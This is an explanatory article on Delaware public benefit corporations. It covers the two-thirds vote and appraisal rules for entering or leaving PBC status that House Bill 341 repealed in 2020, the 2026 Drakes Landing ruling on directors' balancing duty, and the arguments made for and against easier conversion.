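# Delaware's 2020 change to the rules for becoming or ceasing to be a public benefit corporation

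## What a Delaware public benefit corporation is and how its charter is changed

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose charter names one or more public benefits that its directors must weigh alongside the financial interests of stockholders. Delaware created its version of the PBC in 2013. By 2020, a Delaware company needed a two-thirds stockholder vote to become a PBC or to stop being one. House Bill 341, signed that July, repealed this requirement, and companies now make either change through the ordinary procedure for amending a charter.

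### What the charter must contain

The charter, formally the certificate of incorporation, is the document a company files with the state to come into existence, and it sets the company's basic rules. The provisions specific to PBCs are in sections 361 to 368 of Delaware's General Corporation Law, a subchapter titled *Public Benefit Corporations*. The rest of that law applies to a PBC as it does to a conventional corporation (a Delaware for-profit company without PBC status), except where the subchapter adds or changes a requirement. The subchapter no longer has its own voting rule for conversion, so the general rule on charter amendments applies.

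Section 362 requires the charter's heading to state that the company is a PBC, and the clause describing the company's business or purpose to identify at least one specific public benefit, its "stated benefit". The statute defines a public benefit very broadly, as a positive effect, or a reduction of negative effects, on some category of people, entities, communities or interests other than the stockholders in their role as stockholders. Its examples include artistic, religious, scientific and technological effects, but the list is open-ended. Section 362 sets no minimum size for the effect.

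A public benefit corporation may put "PBC" in its name. If it does not, it must tell anyone to whom it issues shares that it is a PBC, unless it has federally registered securities. Every PBC must identify itself as one on its stock certificates and in notices of stockholder meetings. At least once every two years, it must also send its stockholders a statement on how it has promoted its stated benefit and the interests of the people its conduct affects. The board chooses the objectives and measures for this statement, reports facts based on them, and assesses the company's success. The company does not have to publish the statement or use an outside assessor unless its charter or bylaws require it.

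### PBC status and B Corp certification

PBC status is a legal form that a company acquires by filing a charter with the state. Many people confuse it with "B Corp" certification because the names are similar. That certification is a private label from B Lab, a nonprofit that has assessed companies against its own social and environmental standards since 2006.

B Lab's *Benefit Corporation vs. B Corp* (2023) explains that a limited liability company or a cooperative can be a B Corp. A company that adopts benefit corporation status does not have to meet a performance standard, and it reports on itself. B Lab requires an ordinary corporation to adopt benefit status before certification if its state offers that status, but a Delaware PBC does not have to seek certification.

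Some of the confusion arises because B Lab's founders also devised the benefit corporation as a legal status, which Maryland was the first to enact, in 2010. Delaware's version requires less disclosure than the model law that B Lab promotes, which requires a company to report publicly every year using a third party's standard. The term itself adds to the confusion, because in New York and California "public benefit corporation" can mean a different kind of entity, such as a nonprofit.

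Certification has since become more demanding. Under the rules for 2026 onwards, set out in Brown's *Certifying on the New B Lab Standards* (2025), outside auditors examine each company, certificates last five years, and a company must correct any major failure before it can certify. More than 10,700 companies in 104 countries held the label in May 2026, according to B Lab's *B Corp Turns 20* (2026). Certification does not affect a Delaware charter. A PBC that loses its certificate keeps the same legal duties and must amend its charter to shed them.

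### The balancing duty

Directors of a conventional Delaware corporation work for the stockholders. They may look after employees, customers or the environment only as a means of raising the company's long-term value to stockholders. For example, a board can raise wages because it expects better staff to bring in more profit, but it cannot accept permanently lower profit simply because it thinks the workers deserve the money.

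Section 365 replaces that single aim for a PBC. The board must manage the company to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of the people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the stated benefit. The statute assigns no weights to these interests, so one board could act much as a conventional board would, another could act very differently, and both could comply.

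The same section makes the duty hard to enforce against an individual director. A director meets their fiduciary duties (the legal duties of care and loyalty) in a balancing decision if the decision is informed, the director is disinterested, and the decision is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest in balancing, unless it would do so at a conventional corporation. Delaware also lets a company's charter exempt directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for bad faith or disloyalty. Under section 365, a failure to balance counts as neither bad faith nor disloyalty if the director has no conflict of interest and the charter does not provide otherwise, so the exemption covers it.

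No court ruled directly on any of this for thirteen years, until the Court of Chancery, Delaware's specialist business court, decided *Drakes Landing Associates L.P. vs Tilden Park Capital Management L.P* on July 29, 2026. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook (2026) dismissed the suit, which was brought by stockholders of MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students. In early 2025 MPower had less cash than its loan agreements required. Two of its lenders, Tilden Park and King Street, already owned about a quarter of the stock. They offered new money on terms that would also convert about $109 million of existing debt into shares, raising their holding to almost 85%. The final conversion price was $2.25 a share, compared with $15.50 in the company's last funding round in 2021. Holders of more than half the stock objected and asked for a vote but never got one. A committee of three independent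 directors approved the deal.

When control of a conventional corporation is sold, the *Revlon* doctrine, named after a 1986 Delaware case, requires directors to seek the best value reasonably available for stockholders. Cook held that PBC directors cannot have this duty, because a board told to pursue price alone could not also do the balancing required of a PBC. Cook did not decide whether a court could still review such a sale more strictly than an everyday business decision, by asking whether the board's balancing fell within a reasonable range. The protection in section 365 was enough to end the case.

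Cook's reasoning makes it hard to challenge a PBC's board. He treated the "ordinary, sound judgment" test as equivalent to waste, which requires that the company get essentially nothing for what it gives up. MPower got cash that it badly needed. On whether the directors had informed themselves, the stockholders complained only of a poor search for better offers. That complaint concerned their own financial interests, and Cook also wanted allegations about the other interests the board had to balance. An investor whose main complaint is price must therefore also make allegations about how the board studied the effects on students, staff or others affected by the company's conduct.

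*Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, by Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, describes the ruling as giving boards significant protection and flexibility. That seems right, though the case was not much of a test, and a better-prepared complaint might get further. The stockholders conceded that the committee was disinterested and that they had no facts showing gross negligence. They first argued in a brief, after filing their complaint, that no balancing had taken place, and they had never used their statutory right to request the company's records.

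### Who can sue

Only stockholders who own enough stock can enforce the balancing duty. Under section 365, a director owes no duty to a person just because that person has an interest in the stated benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. A student who relies on MPower's loans, or a neighbour of a PBC's factory, therefore has no claim under these provisions even if the board neglects them.

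Section 367 sets how much stock plaintiffs must own to sue. At a private company, they must own, alone or together, at least 2% of the outstanding shares on the day they sue. At a company listed on a national securities exchange, they must own at least 2% or shares with a market value of at least $2 million, whichever is less. The $2 million threshold is lower when the company is worth more than $100 million.

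For large companies, the threshold is much lower if the company is listed. If a listed PBC is worth $10 billion, an investor with $2 million of stock, or 0.02% of the company, can sue. At a private PBC of the same value, the plaintiffs would need about $200 million of stock between them. The threshold applies to every suit to enforce the duty, including derivative suits, in which a stockholder sues on the company's behalf and must meet further conditions. The MPower plaintiffs owned nearly 30% of the common stock, so their stake was large enough.

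### Amending the charter

A company becomes a PBC by adding the required provisions to its charter and stops being one by removing them. Before it has received any payment for its stock, its directors (or its incorporators, if it has no directors yet) can make either change alone. After that, the company must follow section 242, in the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock*.

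To amend the charter, the board first adopts a resolution that sets out the proposed amendment and declares it advisable. The board also either calls a special meeting of stockholders or puts the amendment on the agenda of the next annual meeting. The stockholders then vote. If the amendment passes, the company files a certificate with the state and the change takes effect. If the resolution reserved the right, the board may abandon the amendment after the stockholders have approved it, any time before the filing takes effect.

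Stockholders cannot start this process. Open Casebook, an online law textbook, stresses that neither the board nor a majority of the stockholders can impose an amendment on the other. An investor with 60% of the votes who wants a company to become a PBC, or to stop being one, has to persuade the directors to propose the change or elect directors who will. When directors of an existing PBC declare an exit advisable, they still have the balancing duty and the protection that comes with it.

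Section 242 requires a charter amendment to win a majority of all outstanding stock entitled to vote, rather than a majority of the votes cast, so not voting has the same effect as voting against. Suppose a company has 10 million voting shares, with 4.5 million voted in favour of an amendment and 2.5 million against. The amendment fails despite winning 64% of the votes cast, because it needed more than 5 million.

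The law relaxes this rule for a few routine changes. Unless its charter provides otherwise, a company can change its name without any stockholder vote, and a listed company can increase its authorized shares if more votes are cast for the increase than against it. Neither exception covers changes to the stated benefit, which is part of the company's purpose, so a PBC's board could drop "PBC" from the name but could not delete the benefit without a stockholder vote.

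Some amendments also need a class vote, which is separate approval by a majority of one class of stock. Section 242 requires this vote when an amendment would change the number of the class's authorized shares or their par value (a nominal amount fixed in the charter), or would adversely alter the "powers, preferences, or special rights" of its shares. If the amendment would harm only one series within a class, that series votes separately.

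The Delaware Supreme Court considered the meaning of "special rights" in a dispute over charter amendments that Fox and Snap made in 2022 to shield officers from certain damages claims. Holders of non-voting stock argued that they had lost a power to sue and were owed a class vote, as Chief Justice Seitz (2024) recounted. The court disagreed, holding that the phrase covers only rights that the charter itself gives to a class, according to Justia's *In re Fox Corporation/Snap Inc. Section 242 Litigation*. The same reasoning suggests that becoming or ceasing to be a PBC does not by itself require a class vote, since the change affects what directors owe to every stockholder alike. A company with preferred stock would still have to check what rights its charter gives those holders.

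All of these are minimum requirements. A charter can require a larger vote than the statute does, and the company can then remove that provision only by the same larger vote.

### Appraisal

A stockholder who loses a vote normally keeps the same shares on new terms. An appraisal right instead lets a stockholder who opposes certain transactions demand cash for their shares, at a fair value that the Court of Chancery determines.

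Suppose a private company agrees to a merger that pays $25 a share. An investor with 1,000 shares thinks the price is too low, votes no and demands appraisal. If the court finds that the fair value is $30 a share, the investor receives $30,000 plus interest instead of $25,000. If the court finds that it is $22, the investor receives $22,000 plus interest and would probably have been better off accepting the deal.

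Under section 262 of the Delaware Code, an investor seeking appraisal must deliver a written demand before the vote, must not vote in favour, and must hold the shares until the transaction takes effect. Voting no does not count as a demand. Either side then has 120 days to petition the court. The court's valuation excludes any gain expected from the transaction itself. Interest normally runs at five percentage points above the Federal Reserve's discount rate, compounded quarterly. The company must find the cash to pay, but does not know how much it will need until the court rules. A few large holders demanding appraisal at once could strain a young private business.

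Appraisal rights are narrower at public companies. Holders of listed shares, or of shares with more than 2,000 holders of record, generally have no appraisal right if the deal gives them stock in the surviving company or in another widely held company. They do have the right if they must accept cash.

Section 262 gives stockholders appraisal rights in mergers and in several other transactions that change a company's legal form or jurisdiction. Charter amendments do not carry these rights unless the company's own charter grants them, so a stockholder who dislikes an ordinary amendment must accept it or sell their shares. Until 2020, Delaware made an exception for some PBC conversions.

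## The rules for entering and leaving from 2013 to 2020

Section 363 of Delaware's General Corporation Law set special rules for entry (a conventional corporation becoming a PBC) and exit (a PBC becoming a conventional corporation). These rules overrode the ordinary majority rule for charter amendments. The last version before the repeal is in the Delaware Code's *Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights* (2019). Subsection (a) set the vote required for entry, subsection (b) gave some stockholders an appraisal right, and subsection (c) set the vote required for exit and for changing the stated benefit.

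### The vote to become a PBC

Under subsection (a), a conventional corporation needed the approval of two-thirds of its outstanding stock entitled to vote to add a stated benefit to its charter. The board also had to propose the amendment. Alexander (2016) points out in *The Public Benefit Corporation Guidebook* that the directors owed their duties to stockholders alone at that point, so they had to conclude that becoming a PBC was in the stockholders' best interest. Alexander, a Delaware corporate lawyer, helped draft the PBC statute and later became head of legal policy at B Lab.

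The same vote applied to a merger in which the company's stockholders would become stockholders of a PBC. Without this rule, a board could have avoided the two-thirds vote by merging the company into a PBC with an ordinary majority. If a conventional software company merged into a PBC and its stockholders received the PBC's shares, two-thirds of the software company's stock had to approve. If the PBC paid cash instead, subsection (a) did not apply, because the software company's stockholders ended up with no stake in a PBC. The rule also covered mergers into a "similar entity", such as a benefit corporation formed in another state.

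A company did not need the two-thirds vote if it was formed as a PBC or had not yet received payment for any stock. A limited liability company that converted into a Delaware corporation could file a PBC charter as part of the conversion. The vote was therefore an obstacle mainly for existing corporations with outside investors.

### The vote to leave or to change the stated benefit

Subsection (c) required a two-thirds vote before a PBC could delete or amend its stated benefit, even if the amendment strengthened the benefit. A PBC that had promised to improve literacy in one city needed the votes of two-thirds of its stock to extend the promise to the whole state, the same vote it needed to drop the promise.

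The same subsection required a two-thirds vote to change or remove a charter provision that promised more reporting than the statutory minimum, such as annual or public reports. Adding such a provision for the first time did not require that vote, according to Alexander. A company could also put these promises in its bylaws, where subsection (c) did not protect them.

Subsection (c) also required a two-thirds vote for mergers that would leave a PBC's stockholders with shares in a company that was not a PBC or similar entity "and" whose charter lacked identical provisions on the stated benefit or reporting. Read literally, the "and" meant that both conditions had to hold, so a PBC could merge into another PBC with a different stated benefit without a two-thirds vote. Alexander, however, lists such a merger among the transactions that needed one. His reading fits the subsection's purpose better,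 since a PBC otherwise needed two-thirds approval to change its stated benefit, but it is hard to reconcile with the wording.

### Mergers for cash

The merger rule in subsection (c) applied only if the PBC's shares became, or their holders received, "shares or other equity interests" in a company that was not a PBC. Cash is neither, so under the plain wording a buyer who paid only cash could acquire a PBC with the ordinary merger vote, a majority of the outstanding stock.

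Alexander agrees where the target company remained a PBC, but leaves the question open where it lost that status in the same deal. In a typical cash acquisition, the buyer sets up a shell company and merges it into the target. The target survives, its old stockholders receive cash, and the buyer's shares in the shell become shares of the target. The merger can also give the target a new charter that states no public benefit. Alexander thought the two-thirds vote would apply if the old shares counted as having "become" shares of a conventional corporation. That reading seems strained, because the old shares became a right to cash and the buyer's new shares came from the shell.

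The word "become" mattered more when stockholders kept their shares. Alexander cites a 1998 Delaware Supreme Court case, *Elliott Associates v. Avatex*, for the principle that a right to vote on a charter amendment does not automatically cover a merger with the same effect. A PBC might therefore have tried to avoid the two-thirds vote by merging with an empty subsidiary and using the merger to rewrite its charter. In Alexander's view, the merger rule would still have required that vote, because the stockholders' existing shares would have become shares of a conventional corporation.

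The uncertainty mattered little to a cash buyer, who could keep the target's PBC status through the merger and then, as the only stockholder, approve an exit with 100% of the votes. Stockholders who wanted the mission to survive a cash sale had to rely on the board to negotiate for it. Alexander suggests that the merger agreement include commitments about the company's later conduct and name people who could enforce them, though he expects buyers to resist.

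### How the thresholds changed in 2015

The original PBC statute, the Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 47*, took effect on August 1, 2013. It required approval by 90% of each class of stock for entry and two-thirds of each class for exit, including shares that normally had no vote. The General Assembly's *Senate Bill 75*, signed in June 2015, replaced the class votes for both entry and exit with a single vote requiring two-thirds of the stock entitled to vote.

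| | From August 2013 | From August 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Becoming a PBC | 90% of each class | Two-thirds of the outstanding stock entitled to vote |
| Leaving, or changing the stated benefit | Two-thirds of each class | Two-thirds of the outstanding stock entitled to vote |
| Non-voting shares | Counted | Not counted |
| Appraisal right on becoming a PBC | All stockholders who had not approved | The same, with an exception for most listed or widely held shares |
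| Appraisal right on leaving by charter amendment | None | None |

A client alert from the Delaware law firm Potter Anderson, *Delaware Makes it Easier for Corporations to Become Public Benefit Corporations* (2020), gives the original threshold as 90% for both entering and leaving. That is wrong for leaving, which never required more than two-thirds.

The official synopsis of the 2015 bill gives no reason for changing the required approval. Alexander attributes the change to a concern that companies could not use the statute if they needed approval from 90% of every class. Under that rule, the holders of just over a tenth of a small class of non-voting shares could block a conversion that all the other stockholders wanted.

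Exit also became easier, even though the required fraction stayed at two-thirds. *2015 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law* (Wolters and Matthews, 2015) explains that the bill removed the separate class votes and the votes of non-voting stock, and applied the new rule to both entering and leaving. In a PBC with 6 million common shares and 1 million preferred shares, each with one vote, an investor with 400,000 preferred shares could block an exit alone before August 2015, because the remaining 600,000 fell short of two-thirds of that class. Afterwards, the same investor had less than 6% of a single combined vote and needed many more votes from other shareholders to block an exit, unless the company's charter gave the preferred stock a separate vote.

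### Who had the appraisal right

Subsection (b) gave an appraisal right only on entry. Any stockholder of "a corporation that is not a public benefit corporation" had the right if they held shares immediately before the company became a PBC by charter amendment, or before a merger that exchanged those shares for shares in a PBC. The right did not cover stockholders of an existing PBC, so those who voted against a charter amendment to give up PBC status or adopt a different stated benefit had no right under section 363 to be bought out.

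When Delaware created the appraisal right in 2013, it also amended the procedural rules in section 262, its general appraisal law, to cover charter amendments under section 363(a), the entry provision. It did not extend them to amendments under section 363(c), the exit provision.

Accounts of the law differ on this point. Potter Anderson's alert first describes the right as applying to a conversion "to or from" a PBC, but later correctly limits it to stockholders of conventional corporations. Alexander's guidebook extends the right to stockholders of a PBC that changes its purpose, but its appendix on appraisal lists only cases of entry. Greenberg Traurig's *2020 Amendments to the General Corporation Law of the State of Delaware* (2020) and an article on JD Supra (2020) both describe the right as covering only entry, which matches the statute.

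To use the right, a stockholder followed the usual steps in section 262. If the company held a meeting, it had to tell stockholders about the right at least 20 days before. If it acted by written consent instead, as many private companies do, Alexander explains that the notice could come up to ten days after the conversion took effect, and stockholders then had 20 days to demand payment.

The original appraisal right had no exception for listed companies, so stockholders could demand a court valuation even if they could have sold their shares on an exchange. The 2015 act added a "market-out" exception for listed and widely held shares, matching the one in section 262. Holders of listed stock could then no longer seek appraisal if their company became a PBC by amending its own charter, but they still could if they received shares in a private PBC through a merger.

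After 2015, the appraisal right in subsection (b) mattered mostly at private companies that converted by charter amendment. It added little in mergers because section 262 already provided appraisal rights in many of them.

Lowering the vote also increased the cash a private company might have to pay. Under the 2013 rule, holders of at least 90% of each class had to approve, which left at most 10% able to demand appraisal. Under the 2015 rule, a conversion could pass with a third of the voting stock still able to demand it. For example, if a company had 3 million voting shares worth $20 each and only just won its two-thirds vote, holders of up to 1 million shares could have claimed about $20 million. Holders of non-voting shares could no longer vote on the conversion, but they appear to have kept their right to be paid, because subsection (b) covered "any stockholder".

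When a PBC merged, its stockholders could still have an appraisal right under section 262. Alexander, Hamermesh and colleagues (2014), in *M&A Under Delaware's Public Benefit Corporation Statute*, concluded that this right would generally be available, but saw a difficulty in defining "fair value" at a company that does not exist only for profit. A court could value the business as the board actually ran it, leaving out any profit given up for the stated benefit. It could also add back the cost of pursuing the benefit, or add the value of the benefit itself. Alexander and colleagues thought a court would most likely choose the first approach, because either addition would give the departing stockholder more than a proportionate share of the company.

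### The reasons for the protections

When a conventional corporation becomes a PBC, the terms of every share change, including those held by people who voted no, because the directors no longer work for the stockholders alone. The entry rules' high vote requirement ensured that a conversion had broad support, and appraisal gave private-company investors a way out when they might have had no one to sell to. Investors in listed companies could sell on the market, which is the usual argument for excluding them from appraisal, but the price might already have fallen on news of the conversion.

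Some lawyers wondered whether a conventional corporation could write duties to employees or the public into its charter without becoming a PBC. Alexander thought a court would probably reject such a provision, partly because a simple majority could otherwise make much the same change without the two-thirds vote or appraisal.

The two-thirds vote for exit had a different purpose. It stopped a bare majority from abandoning the stated benefit, which may have been why some investors bought the PBC's shares. Alexander also saw the vote as leverage in merger talks. If socially minded investors could block a deal, the board had a practical reason to consider employees, communities and the stated benefit when it negotiated. This protection depended on who owned the stock, because the people the benefit was meant to help had no vote. If nearly all the stockholders wanted to leave, the two-thirds requirement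 could not stop them.

Section 363 protected investors from unwanted entry more strongly than it protected them from unwanted exit. One possible justification is that exit strengthens a stockholder's financial claim on the company, while appraisal compensates only for financial value. But this doesn't address the loss to an investor who accepted lower returns for the sake of the mission. In a private company, that investor could be just as unable to sell as someone who objected to entry, but had only a vote and no right to appraisal.

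### The model statute's minimum status vote

Most states with benefit corporations based their laws on the model statute that B Lab promotes. Alexander counted 29 states, plus the District of Columbia, that had adopted some version of it by 2016. The model requires a "minimum status vote" to become a benefit corporation or to stop being one. Under the definition in a Missouri House of Representatives bill, shareholders of every class or series may vote, even if the company's documents normally deny them a vote, and at least two-thirds of the votes in each class or series must be in favour. Any higher requirement in the company's documents still applies. The Nevada Revised Statutes' *“Minimum status vote” defined* (2019) is similar.

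Delaware's original exit vote was nearly the same as the model's, but its 90% entry vote was much stricter. The 2015 act made Delaware more lenient than the model for both entering and leaving, because a company no longer had to get the approval of each class of shares or count its non-voting shares.

States have also varied the model. California requires the minimum status vote for entry, and Section 14603 of its Corporations Code lets dissenting shareholders require the company to buy their shares at fair market value. This is close to Delaware's old appraisal right. Vermont requires a two-thirds vote to end benefit status, but it requires a separate two-thirds vote of a class only if that class is entitled to vote as a group. A Vermont board must also explain in the meeting notice why it proposes to end the company's benefit status and what the effect will be, which Section 363 never required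 of a Delaware board.

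## House Bill 341: what it repealed and why

### How the bill passed

Delaware repealed the special conversion rules in its yearly update to the General Corporation Law. The state's bar association proposed the amendments, according to Micheletti's *Delaware Corporate Law Amendments Address Emergency Powers, Public Benefit Corporations*. Some years earlier, when Alexander chaired the bar committee that oversees changes to this law, B Lab approached the committee, he recounts in Lead Change Group's *Benefit Corporation Law and Governance*. The yearly amendments generally become law around July, according to *2020 Proposed Amendments to the General Corporation Law* (2020), which the Delaware law firm Richards, Layton & Finger published while the bill was pending.

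The bill went from introduction to signature in under six weeks. Plural Policy's *HB 341* (2020), a record drawn from the legislature's website, shows that it was introduced on June 5, 2020, and sent to the House Judiciary Committee that day. The House passed it 40 to 1 on June 18, and the Senate passed it 21 to 0 on June 23. Both chambers suspended their rules to vote, and the record lists no committee report. Governor John Carney signed the bill on July 16.

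The bill's main sponsors were Representatives Lynn, Bush and Griffith and Senators Brown, Delcollo, Hansen and Townsend. Five more legislators added their names, and LegiScan's *DE HB341* (2020) lists nine Democrats and three Republicans in all.

The PBC changes took up four of the bill's 21 amending sections. The rest dealt with matters such as electronic signatures, officers' legal costs and filing fees. The most urgent part, which concerned the pandemic, let boards postpone stockholder meetings and dividend payments during an emergency, retroactive to January 1, 2020. But the pandemic probably does not explain how quickly the bill passed, because a companion bill on limited liability companies passed both chambers on the same days. The legislature seems to have treated the whole package as a routine update.

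### What the bill removed

The Delaware General Assembly's *Chapter 256*, the enacted text, struck out subsections (a), (b) and (c) of section 363. This removed the two-thirds vote and the appraisal right that applied when a corporation became a public benefit corporation, and the two-thirds vote that applied when it ceased to be one.

The synopsis at the end of the Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill No. 341* (2020) describes the bill as lowering the vote required to become or cease to be a public benefit corporation (PBC) from two-thirds to a majority. The bill does this by repealing the special rules for these votes, which leaves the ordinary majority rules for charter amendments and mergers in force. It adds no majority rule specific to PBCs, so if Delaware changes the general rules, the vote for entering or leaving PBC status will change too.

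The synopsis mentions only conversions between the two kinds of company, but the repeal of subsection (c) also lets a majority rewrite the stated benefit or the reporting promises of a company that remains a PBC. A PBC founded to lend to students from poor families could replace that purpose with a general commitment to education, with no more votes than any other charter amendment needs. Goodwin's *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Solidifies Delaware’s Status as Welcoming* (2020), a law firm's note to clients, does list this change.

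A nonprofit nonstock corporation, which has members instead of stockholders, still cannot merge with a PBC. This restriction, formerly subsection (d), is now all that section 363 contains, and the legislature renamed the section "Nonprofit nonstock corporations" to match.

The bill also deleted the references to section 363 from section 262, the general appraisal law. The ordinary appraisal right in mergers stayed in place, and Richards, Layton & Finger expected that many mergers with PBCs would still trigger it.

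### When the changes took effect

The new voting rules applied from July 16, 2020, the day the governor signed the bill. The legislature repealed the appraisal right in mergers only for agreements signed on or after that date. For a short-form merger, in which a parent company absorbs a subsidiary it almost wholly owns, the relevant date was the day the board adopted its resolution.

| How a conventional corporation became a PBC or merged into one | Vote required by statute | Appraisal right under section 363 |
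|---|---|---|
| Charter amendment completed before July 16, 2020 | Two-thirds | Yes, except for most listed or widely held shares |
| Charter amendment put to a vote on or after July 16 | Majority | No |
| Merger agreed before July 16, put to a vote on or after it | Majority | Yes, with the same exception |
| Merger agreed on or after July 16 | Majority | No, though section 262 may still give one |

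The exception did not cover the two-thirds vote, so a merger already under way could combine the new majority vote with the old appraisal right. If a private company had agreed on July 1 to merge into a PBC and its stockholders voted in August, a bare majority could approve the deal, and the holders of almost half the stock could then demand payment in cash. Under the old rules, holders of no more than a third of the voting stock could have done so.

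### Directors who own stock, and stockholders who sue

House Bill 341 also added a rule to section 365 that owning a PBC's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest when balancing profit with other interests. Richards, Layton & Finger explained that, without this rule, a stockholder could have challenged a decision by arguing that directors with shares would naturally favour profit over the stated benefit.

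A shareholding that would create a conflict of interest for a director at a conventional corporation still creates one at a public benefit corporation. For example, a director might hold preferred shares that are paid first when the company is sold. If a proposed sale would pay those shares in full and leave the common stockholders with nothing, the director could have a conflict.

The second change to section 365 protected disinterested directors by default. Before the bill, a disinterested director's failure to balance could count as bad faith or disloyalty unless the PBC's charter ruled that out. The new default applied to existing PBCs as well as new ones, and a company that wants to hold its directors to a stricter standard must now put that in its charter. The protection matters for directors' legal costs as well as for damages, because a company can refuse to cover those costs if a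 director acted in bad faith.

Section 367, on who can sue, had allowed stockholders above the ownership threshold to "maintain a derivative lawsuit" to enforce the balancing duty. It did not mention direct suits, in which stockholders sue over harm to themselves instead of on the company's behalf, so a stockholder with a few shares could have argued that the threshold did not apply to them. The new wording ruled out that argument by covering "any individual, derivative or any other type of action". The synopsis calls this a clarification, which suggests that the drafters thought the threshold already applied to direct suits.

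These changes also affect a company's decision to stop being a PBC. If a private PBC's directors recommend doing so without considering its stated public benefit, an investor with 1% of the stock cannot sue alone to enforce the directors' balancing duty. The investor would have to find others with at least another 1%, and could not rely on the directors' shareholdings alone to show a conflict of interest.

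### The case for repeal

The synopsis describes the old and new conversion rules in section 363 but gives no reason for the change. It does give reasons for some other parts of the bill, such as correcting "erroneous references" to foreign partnerships and matching the Secretary of State's current practice. The explanations that follow come from law firms, most of them writing to clients in 2020, and the legislators who voted for the bill may have had other reasons.

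Richards, Layton & Finger made the broadest argument. Delaware's corporation law is an "enabling" statute, meaning it mostly leaves companies free to choose how to govern themselves. The firm wrote that after a few years of experience with PBCs, and with growing interest in corporate social responsibility, people began to ask whether such a flexible law needed special hurdles for conversion. Morrison & Foerster noted in *Delaware Legislature Passes Amendment On Public Benefit Corporations* (2020) that charter amendments and mergers generally require a majority vote.

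A majority can approve a merger that cashes out every stockholder and ends their investment. Becoming a PBC leaves stockholders with their shares, so it is hard to see why it should need more votes than such a merger, even if changing whom the directors must serve is more fundamental than most charter amendments.

The law firms agreed most clearly about the cost of appraisal. Goodwin wrote that appraisal rights "frequently deterred" companies from converting, and Richards, Layton & Finger thought that few private companies would risk the cash payout. Wilson Sonsini Goodrich & Rosati mentioned the expense of appraisal litigation and the difficulty of funding an award. None of the firms counted the companies that had considered converting and given up, but their explanation is plausible for private companies because a board could not know the cost before the vote.

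Most stockholders of listed companies lost the right to appraisal in such conversions in 2015, yet WSGR knew of no listed Delaware corporation that had converted in the following five years. Appraisal therefore does not explain why listed companies did not convert. The two-thirds vote may have been part of the reason. If holders of 80% of the stock voted, the old rule required about 83% of the votes cast to approve a conversion, compared with about 63% under a majority rule.

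There may also have been little demand. WSGR observed that the vast majority of startups were still choosing the conventional form. The old rules did not apply to new companies, so they cannot have been what deterred most founders. Ropes & Gray's *Taking a Fresh Look at Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* (2020) describes the PBC before the repeal as often "an impractical or unavailable alternative". That description fits an established company with many investors much better than a new one.

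Supporters of the bill could nonetheless point to growing interest in companies that serve more than their stockholders. In August 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, stopped endorsing the view that companies should be run primarily for stockholders and said they should also benefit customers, employees, suppliers and communities. WSGR connected the PBC changes to the Roundtable's statement, the pandemic and the 2020 protests over racial inequality. Potter Anderson noted that the amendments coincided with more interest in companies' social impact.

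Morrison & Foerster gave the most direct account of who wanted the change, saying the "impact community" (investors and entrepreneurs who seek social results as well as profit) had encouraged legislators to make PBC status easier to adopt. The firm said this community also wanted clearer rules on directors' liability, partly so that qualified people would be willing to serve on PBC boards. This would explain why the bill changed sections 365 and 367 at the same time as the voting rules. The firm did not name the groups involved.

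Competition with other states was probably another motive. Goodwin concluded that the bill had strengthened Delaware's position as the friendliest state for PBCs. Delaware already had lighter reporting rules than many states, but like almost every other state with a benefit corporation law, it had required a two-thirds vote. The synopsis does not mention competition, but the companion bill was meant to keep Delaware's limited liability company law up to date and maintain its "national preeminence", according to the abstract in Plural Policy's *HB 344* (2020). The legislature probably had the same aim for its corporation law, which it updated on the same day.

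### Why the bill also made leaving easier

Most of these reasons support easier entry and have little to do with exit. The fear of cash payouts could not justify a lower vote for leaving, because the appraisal right had applied only to entry. Growing interest in social responsibility was a reason to make it easier for companies to take on a stated benefit and, if anything, harder to drop one. Potter Anderson and WSGR both presented the bill in their headlines as making it easier to become a PBC. Richards, Layton & Finger's *Elimination of Statutory Barriers* (2021) described its effect the same way months later.

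The synopsis mentions the lower vote requirements for entry and exit in a single sentence and gives no separate reason for easing exit. The argument from flexibility applies to both, since a law that lets companies choose their governance can also let them reverse that choice. But it does not address the people who had relied on the earlier choice.

Goodwin gave a more specific reason, writing that the two-thirds requirement had discouraged some companies from becoming PBCs because they feared putting off investors, who might worry about limits on "exit scenarios". In venture capital, an exit is when an investor cashes out, typically because the company is sold or lists its shares. An investor in a PBC might have worried that a conventional corporation would offer its own shares for the company and that a third of the stockholders would block the deal. On this view, Delaware made PBC status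 easier to leave so that more companies would adopt it.

The best defence of the change is that it could increase the number of public benefit corporations (PBCs). A founder who wants to adopt a stated benefit often needs the agreement of investors who do not care much about it, and they are more likely to agree if a majority can reverse the decision later. Some companies would then give up PBC status, but the total could still be higher than under a stricter rule. Founders who want a firmer commitment can still require a higher vote in the charter.

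Another argument for using the same threshold in both directions is that a smaller majority should not be able to bind a larger one. If Delaware had lowered only the vote needed to become a PBC, holders of 51% of the stock could have converted a company, and holders of 60% could not have reversed the change a year later. Supporters of a stricter vote for leaving could answer that the PBC form is meant to make a commitment hard to reverse, but they would then have to explain why a bare majority should be able to impose that commitment on everyone else.

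The main objection is that a promise is worth less if a majority can withdraw it. This affects investors who accepted lower returns, and any employees who accepted lower pay, for the sake of the mission. Alexander had valued the leverage that the old rule gave socially minded investors in merger talks, and they now need a larger share of the stock to have it.

Fisch and Davidoff Solomon (2020), in *The “Value” of a Public Benefit Corporation*, raised a version of this objection within three months of the signing. Unlike the law firms, the two law professors discussed easier exit first and mentioned easier entry in parentheses. They asked what PBC status was worth, particularly at a listed company, now that it was easier to abandon. In their view, a PBC's commitment to its social purpose is only as strong as its stockholders' willingness to put that purpose alongside or ahead of profit.

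Their criticism went well beyond the voting threshold. They pointed out that stockholders alone elect a PBC's directors, vote on its mergers and sue to enforce its purpose, just as they hold the main powers at a conventional corporation. Stock prices also put pressure on a listed PBC to earn more, even if some of its investors care about the mission. As an example, they cited Etsy, an online marketplace that went public as a certified B Corp with plans to become a PBC. After it missed its earnings targets, activist investors forced it to give up both the certification and the plan.

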